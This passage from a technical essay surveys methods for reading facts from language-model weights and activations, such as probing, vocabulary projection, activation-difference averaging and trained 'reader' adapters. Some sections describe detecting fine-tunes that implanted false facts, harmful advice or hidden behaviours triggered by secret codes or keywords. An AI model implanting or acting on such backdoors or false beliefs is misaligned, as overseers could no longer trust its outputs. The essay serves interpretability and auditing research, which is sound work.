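Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5 in model A, and 0.6 and 0.9 in model B. The result is 1.5 − (−0.3) = 1.8. If Forger's name only made Princeton sound more likely, the two differences would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

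4. **Repeat it with content-free directions.** Build the probe's direction from pairs of true and false statements, then build a few hundred more with the sign of each pair's difference reversed at random. The real direction should give a clearly larger result than nearly all of these. If the experimenter picks the best layer for the real direction, the random ones need the same choice.

5. **Intervene.** Remove the direction from model A's hidden states by replacing h with h − (w·h)w, where w has length 1, and check whether its answers about Forger change. Removing a random direction should have much less effect. The best direction for reading may be a poor choice here, since Mallen and colleagues found that simple differences between averages influenced a model's output far more than directions from logistic regression did. The intervention also needs repeating under several wordings, because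 Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The intervention should be tested on an open question as well as on a statement the model has to judge true or false. Suppose that removing the direction the probe reads stops model A from accepting "Anya Forger was born in Princeton", but the model still answers "Princeton" when asked where she was born. Then it uses that direction to judge the statement and recalls the fact in some other way.

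## Reading weights without asking about the fact

To probe a model for Anya Forger's birthplace, the experimenter has to write "Anya Forger was born in Princeton" in the prompt, and so must already suspect that the model learned this. Someone who doesn't know what a model has learned can't start this way. Several methods avoid naming the fact, either by not running the model or by running it on an empty prompt, unrelated text or a general question about its training.

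### Capitals in word vectors

A model's weights include the table that gives each token its initial vector, so anyone with the weights can read that table without running the model. Much older and simpler networks also held facts in such tables. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to predict which words appear near each other. They subtracted its vector for "Spain" from its vector for "Madrid" and added the one for "France". The nearest word vector to the result was the one for "Paris".

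Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and Spain is (2,1), Madrid is (2,4) and France is (6,1). Subtracting Spain from Madrid and adding France gives (2,4) − (2,1) + (6,1) = (6,4), and the word whose vector is closest to (6,4) is the candidate for France's capital. This doesn't require running the network, but the investigator still supplies the subject, France, and a complete example of the relation, Spain and Madrid.

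Programs that do this arithmetic usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, showed that without this rule the nearest word is often one of those three. For some relations, skipping the arithmetic and taking the closest neighbour of the third word also works well. A program may therefore return "Paris" because it is close to "France", regardless of what "Madrid" and "Spain" contribute. In that case the weights still link the two words, but the link doesn't identify Paris as the capital.

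In current language models, this table seems to hold only a small part of the model's information about a subject. Geva and colleagues found that most of the information comes from the weights of later layers.

### Translating layers into words

One can read an attention head by multiplying its weights by the model's own word vectors. Let W_VO be the matrix that turns the vector of an attended token into what the head adds to the hidden state. Let E hold the initial vectors, and U the vectors that the model compares with its last hidden state. Ignoring normalisation, the product

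M = E·W_VO·U

has a row and a column for every token. The cell for "France" and "Paris" is the amount by which the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended to the initial vector for "France" and later layers left the result alone. This is the score aᵀWs from the toy memory, calculated for every pair at once, and fact salience is a score of the same kind. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion cells.

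*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) projected attention and MLP weights onto the vocabulary in this way and found many cases where the largest values grouped related words. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) developed the idea into a test called MAPS. The test takes a list of known pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and counts how often the right answer is among the top k tokens in the subject's row. A head that ranks the right capital in the top ten for 40 out of 50 countries scores 0.8. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations and similar operations in six models. The scores correlated with what the heads did when the models ran, and removing high-scoring heads affected the models' predictions.

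A high score needs a control, such as the head's score on shuffled pairs like France–Rome. Suppose a head puts the same ten European capitals at the top of the row for every European country. Paris would then be in France's top ten even though the head doesn't link France to Paris in particular, and the head would score equally well on the shuffled pairs.

A low score is weak evidence that a fact is missing. The projection starts from initial vectors, whereas most heads read hidden states to which earlier layers have added information. A name such as "Iron Man" is more than one token, so it has no initial vector of its own. If an early MLP has to combine the tokens before a head can extract "Marvel", no single matrix contains the fact. The investigator would have to multiply through the earlier layers as well, and because MLPs are not linear, that amounts to running the model on the name.

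When the projection works, it comes closest to the input-free standard. If a head scores Paris far above Rome in the row for France, and the reverse in the row for Italy, its weights link each country to its capital without any prompt. The investigator chooses which rows to read but gives the model no input.

### Sampling from an empty prompt

A model will also write text when given only the marker that starts a document. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated text from GPT-2 this way and from snippets of web pages. They selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Some contained people's names and contact details, so a model can state facts that nobody has asked about.

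The investigator can't choose the facts, however. After the first few words, the model is continuing a prompt that it has written itself. The probability that a text opens with a particular fact is a product:

p(The capital of France is Paris) = p(The capital of France is) × p(Paris | The capital of France is).

Suppose a model begins one text in ten million with "The capital of France is", and then writes "Paris" 95% of the time. A million samples would have only about a 9% chance of including a text that begins with the full sentence. A closed-book question measures the 95%. The one-in-ten-million rate is low because few documents begin that way, which has nothing to do with how well the model has stored the capital.

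Sampling therefore shows what a model tends to say. The model may have stored a fact as firmly as any other even if that fact never appears in the samples. It may also make up some of the statements it produces, which is why Carlini and colleagues had to check their samples against the training data.

### Averages over unrelated text

If the aim is to find out what a recent round of training added, it helps to compare the model with its earlier version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 samples of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's hidden state in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all the samples:

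δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning).

This gives five vectors, which the researchers interpret with a method they call the *Activation Difference Lens*. One part of the method turns each vector into a list of likely words. Another multiplies the vector by a constant and adds it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answers ordinary requests. One test model had learned a preference for cats. When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke included the phrase "cozy cat coffee".

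They applied the method to 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts like those Slocum and colleagues implanted by training on invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a game in which they hide a word, and one to express a love of cats.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It received the word lists and the altered answers, and in some runs it could also send prompts to the models before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, other agents received only the models' ordinary answers. A grader with access to the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5.

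| What the agent had | Extra prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For models with false facts, the agent earned a 2 by naming the topic, such as cake baking. Each of these models had learned between 5 and 15 key statements on its topic, and the agent had to mention specific ones to get a higher grade. So the method is much better at finding the subject of the training than individual facts. The 30% also includes models that had learned behaviours, so it is not a success rate for facts. For the cat-loving model, for instance, the agent could earn the highest grade just by saying that the model loved cats.

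Averaging helps to explain why topics are easier to find than facts. In the toy memory, changing France's capital from Paris to Rome adds (Rome − Paris)·Franceᵀ to the weights. The average change in output over the three cues (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) is (−1/3, 1/3). This average shows a shift from Paris to Rome but not which country it affects. If training also changes Italy's capital from Rome to Paris, the two shifts cancel and the average is (0,0), even though the memory now gives the wrong capital for both countries.

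Real networks aren't linear, so opposite changes may not cancel exactly. But a change that training adds to every text still shows up more strongly in an average than a fact that matters only when its subject appears. Minder and colleagues suspect that the signal is a form of overfitting, in which the model treats any text as if it were about the training topic. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden states that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

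Mixing ordinary web text into the training documents removed most of the signal. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade was never above 2. Mixing also made a small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. A model can therefore learn a fact without leaving a readable trace in the average. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace of broad training to act as a chat assistant, so the method seems to depend on narrow training.

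### Training a model to describe its own update

Another method is to ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned, instead of interpreting its hidden states. Models are usually bad at answering this, so *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Diff Interpretation Tuning*. The researchers made thousands of weight updates whose content they knew and used them to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that lets a fine-tuned model describe its update.

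The adapter is the same for every fine-tuned version of a given model. During training, the researchers add it to one fine-tuned version after another, ask a fixed question and adjust only the adapter to make the right description more probable. They then add it to a version it has not seen. The order of addition doesn't matter, since

(original + update) + adapter = (original + adapter) + update.

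We can therefore view the result either as a model that reports on its own training or as a trained reader with a weight update loaded into it.

In the test closest to factual knowledge, each update came from 100 invented news stories about one event. A single headline summarised all 100 stories but appeared in none of them. The researchers trained the adapter on 8,760 of these updates and tested it on 100 others, asking "What news headline have you been trained on?" This question is topic-free because it doesn't name the event. A language model graded from 1 to 5 how closely each answer matched the true headline.

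| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question without the adapter | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask 20 general questions about recent training | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Have the model write a news story, then summarise it | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Ask the question with the adapter | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The third row shows that the events were fairly easy to elicit without an adapter. Its prompt, "Please generate a short news story", also names no topic, but the models had learned every story as a response to exactly those words. Most facts aren't learned as responses to a general request, so a model that has learned where Forger was born probably wouldn't mention it when asked for a news story.

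Answers with factual errors also received credit. One headline reported that officials had diverted library funds to road repairs. The adapter answered that officials had *delayed* road repairs, and this received a 3. Another answer correctly described a dragon boat race in Vancouver but added that it drew over 10,000 spectators, which was not in the headline, and still received a 5. A high average therefore shows that the adapter usually recovers the event, but not that every detail comes from the weights.

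The adapter did not learn to read updates in general. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to name a topic that a model would mention only when the prompt contained a secret code. On new updates for Qwen3-4B, it scored 4.76 out of 5. When they tried the news adapter on hidden topics and the topic adapter on news, scores for both models fell to between 1.08 and 1.25.

An adapter trained to report the secret codes themselves never succeeded in 100 attempts on any of the five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to trigger a hidden behaviour than to work out which input triggers it. If the same is true of facts, a topic-free question will recover answers more easily than subjects, because the subject's name acts as the trigger. Recovering "Princeton" without the name "Anya Forger" would not be enough to identify the fact about her.

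### Imprint Reader

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) make the fullest attempt to recover complete facts this way. They object that earlier systems for describing updates worked only in narrow domains and readily made up descriptions of empty updates, so they trained their own system, the Reader, to recognise when there is nothing to report.

They also define precisely what it means for a question not to give the fact away. If K is the fact that an update teaches and M is the question put to the Reader, they require

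I(M;K) = 0.

Chen and colleagues drew their questions from a pool of 224 that they call "anchor-free", meaning that the question carries no information about the fact. Suppose the facts were spread evenly over eight subjects. Asking "What did you learn about chemistry?" whenever the fact was about chemistry, and likewise for the other subjects, would reveal log₂8 = 3 bits about the fact. "Summarise the knowledge change you just experienced" reveals nothing about the fact if the researchers pick the question independently of it.

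Both the updates and the Reader start from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B. Training has three steps:

1. Write eight question-and-answer versions of one fact, train a temporary copy of the model on them for 64 steps, and save the change in its weights, Δθ.
2. Add Δθ to the Reader's weights θ_R, ask a topic-free question, and calculate the loss −log p(fact | question, θ_R + Δθ), which is small when the combined model gives the correct description a high probability.
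3. Adjust θ_R to reduce the loss, leave Δθ as it was, and remove it.

The Reader has no access to the questions and answers that produced an update. It was trained on 8,592 updates that taught facts and as many that taught behaviours, such as a particular way of responding to users. A quarter of each batch consisted of controls, half of them empty updates, which change no weights, and half random noise. The correct description of both was that the model had learned nothing new.

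Chen and colleagues set aside 100 facts and 100 behaviours for testing. They had the Reader describe each update 100 times and counted the update as a success if at least one description was right. A language model judged the descriptions. To be right, a description of a fact had to include the subject, the relation, the answer and any necessary qualifications. The Reader succeeded on 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

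For facts, the Reader gave at least one correct description for two of the 100 updates. It wrote 100 descriptions of each update, so between 2 and 200 of the 10,000 descriptions were correct, or 0.02% to 2%. The judge knew the correct fact, but someone auditing an unknown update would also have to work out which description was correct.

### What a failed reading means

The Reader missed 98 of the 100 test facts, even though the weights held all of them in the sense that a closed-book question could retrieve them. Chen and colleagues had kept only facts that the updated model could recall and the original model could not, which excluded 451 others.

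A failed reading therefore tells an investigator almost nothing. Suppose the chance that an update contains a fact is 50% before the Reader tries, and that the Reader never describes a fact that isn't there. After 100 failed attempts, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.5%.

Behaviours may be easier to read than facts because they don't need a specific cue. A model that has learned to answer in a certain style can use that style in answering any question, including one about its training, whereas a fact about Forger normally affects the output only when her name appears. The judge's standard also makes facts harder to read, since the Reader has to state the complete proposition, while an ordinary question would supply the subject and the relation.

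Chen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require the Reader to generate the description. They supplied the correct description and measured the probability the combined model assigned to it with the matching update, with no update, and with an update for another item of the same type. The matching update lowered the loss by 0.223 per token compared with no update, and by 0.126 compared with the other item's update. Just over half of the improvement therefore depended on having the right update, and the rest came from having any real update.

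An improvement of 0.126 per token makes a 30-token description about 43 times as probable. The description can still be far too improbable to appear in 100 attempts, so the improvement is compatible with the low success rate. But the figure averages over facts and behaviours, so it doesn't show how much the Reader gained on facts alone. The swapped updates usually concerned a different topic, too. A Reader that detected only an update's topic would give a chemical fact a higher probability with an update about chemistry than with one about history, even if it couldn't identify which chemical fact the model had learned.

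The controls with empty and random updates leave a similar gap. The Reader's loss on them fell quickly in training, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often the finished Reader invents a fact for an update that contains none. Random noise may also be easy to tell apart from a trained update, so an update that taught a behaviour but no fact would be a harder control.

### What a correct reading would prove

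A complete and correct description would be good evidence that the update contains the fact. The question contains no hint, the original model could not answer it, and the fact was not among those used to train the Reader. If the answer is also hard to guess, the update is the only plausible source.

The evidence still depends on a trained reader. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the information in the update is usable by this reader. The original model can't describe its updates without such training, so a successful reading doesn't show that the model was aware of having learned something.

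The combined model also has to run on a prompt, though the prompt doesn't have to name a topic. Chen and colleagues describe their method as reading a weight update, but the update affects the output by changing the hidden states that the Reader computes while it answers. Goel and colleagues, whose adapter works similarly, say it is an open question whether the adapter mainly interprets the weights or the hidden states. Projecting weights onto the vocabulary doesn't require running the model, but it can reveal only links that are visible in a single set of weights.

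A more serious limit is that the experimenters isolate the fact beforehand. They subtract the weights before training from the weights after it, which removes everything the model learned earlier. In the toy memory, this would turn W into Paris·Franceᵀ, a grid with only one association. Nobody has a copy of a large model from just before it learned the capital of France, and many other facts would have changed its weights during the same stretch of training.

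Without that subtraction, a topic-free question could not specify a particular fact. Picking one fact out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and a question with I(M;K) = 0 supplies none. A reader could at best list facts, as a model does when it writes from an empty prompt. Goel and colleagues raise the possibility of applying larger versions of their adapter to the original model, but they have not tested this.

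Facts learned in a short, separate round of training may also be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues' narrow training left clear traces in their models, but the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed in web text. Chen and colleagues' training was even narrower, with each update made from eight versions of one fact and no other text. Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its original training does. The success rate of 2% on isolated facts would probably be lower for facts that a model learned along with everything else.

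### Giving the numbers to another model

One way to avoid running the model is to give its weights to another model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to take in the weight matrices of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first taught it to predict what such a network would output. When it had to work through a whole MLP in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, about the same as the 45.1% that a method ignoring the MLP's weights would get. When ordinary code handled the steps between matrix products, accuracy on unseen networks rose to 99%.

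This is evidence that a language model can learn to multiply by weights it receives as input. But predicting a network's output for a given input is another way of running the network. In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues had their model diagnose networks without being given an input for them. It could detect many networks with a hidden trigger, but it answered only fixed questions, such as whether a network had inactive neurons, and none of them concerned a fact.

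General-purpose models can read some information from weights without special training. Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify which game a small network played by reading its weights as text. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Astra read only small networks from raw weights alone in that report, while the work on larger language models used code and repeated tests. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts and did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. When they trained their own networks on three games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

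Goworek and colleagues also tried language models. They trained one to write gibberish after a certain keyword, and asked Astra to tell its weights from those of a normal model without running any code. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts when the examples that taught this behavior appeared throughout training, and in seven out of ten when they came at the end, which could be luck. Its main evidence was that the vectors for a few rare tokens had changed, probably because those tokens appeared in the gibberish. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish.

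### Labels that come from the reader

A model that reads a network's weights and gives the right answer may have had the answer before reading them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this on small networks that classify images. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, all of a network's roughly 125,000 weights as text, without tools or names for the images or classes, and asked what the network had learned.

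One network had learned CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. Claude identified the set and correctly noticed that the weights separated four outputs from the other six. In the usual order of the classes, those four are vehicles and the other six are animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs to move the vehicles to different positions. Claude still found the group of four from the weights, but it named the classes from memory, as if they were in the usual order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

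Claude made the same kind of mistake with less familiar images. One network classified satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said it classified animal photographs. Claude correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but concluded that this output meant "frog" when it meant "trees". When Ahmed scrambled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, Claude became less confident but still guessed CIFAR-10.

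These results come from one model and mostly from single runs. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be too much to expect of a reader. An image classifier's weights don't contain the names of its classes, so a reader has to infer them from visual features. A language model's outputs correspond to words in a known vocabulary, so a projection can label a column "Paris" without guesswork.

The problem can still arise when the reader is a language model with wide general knowledge. If it detects that an update concerns the founding of the World Health Organization, it can supply 1948 from its own weights. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using questions that the original model could not answer. But if the reader learns only the question from the update, and the answer is a recent year or one of a few countries, it could easily guess the answer within a hundred attempts.

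As a control equivalent to rearranging the classes, researchers could compare two updates that differ only in the birthplace they give for Forger. A reader that gets the city from the weights should name Princeton for one and Chicago for the other. If it has detected only that someone called Forger was born somewhere, its guesses should be about the same for both. Researchers would have to count how often it named each city for each update, because a reader given a hundred attempts could eventually name both.
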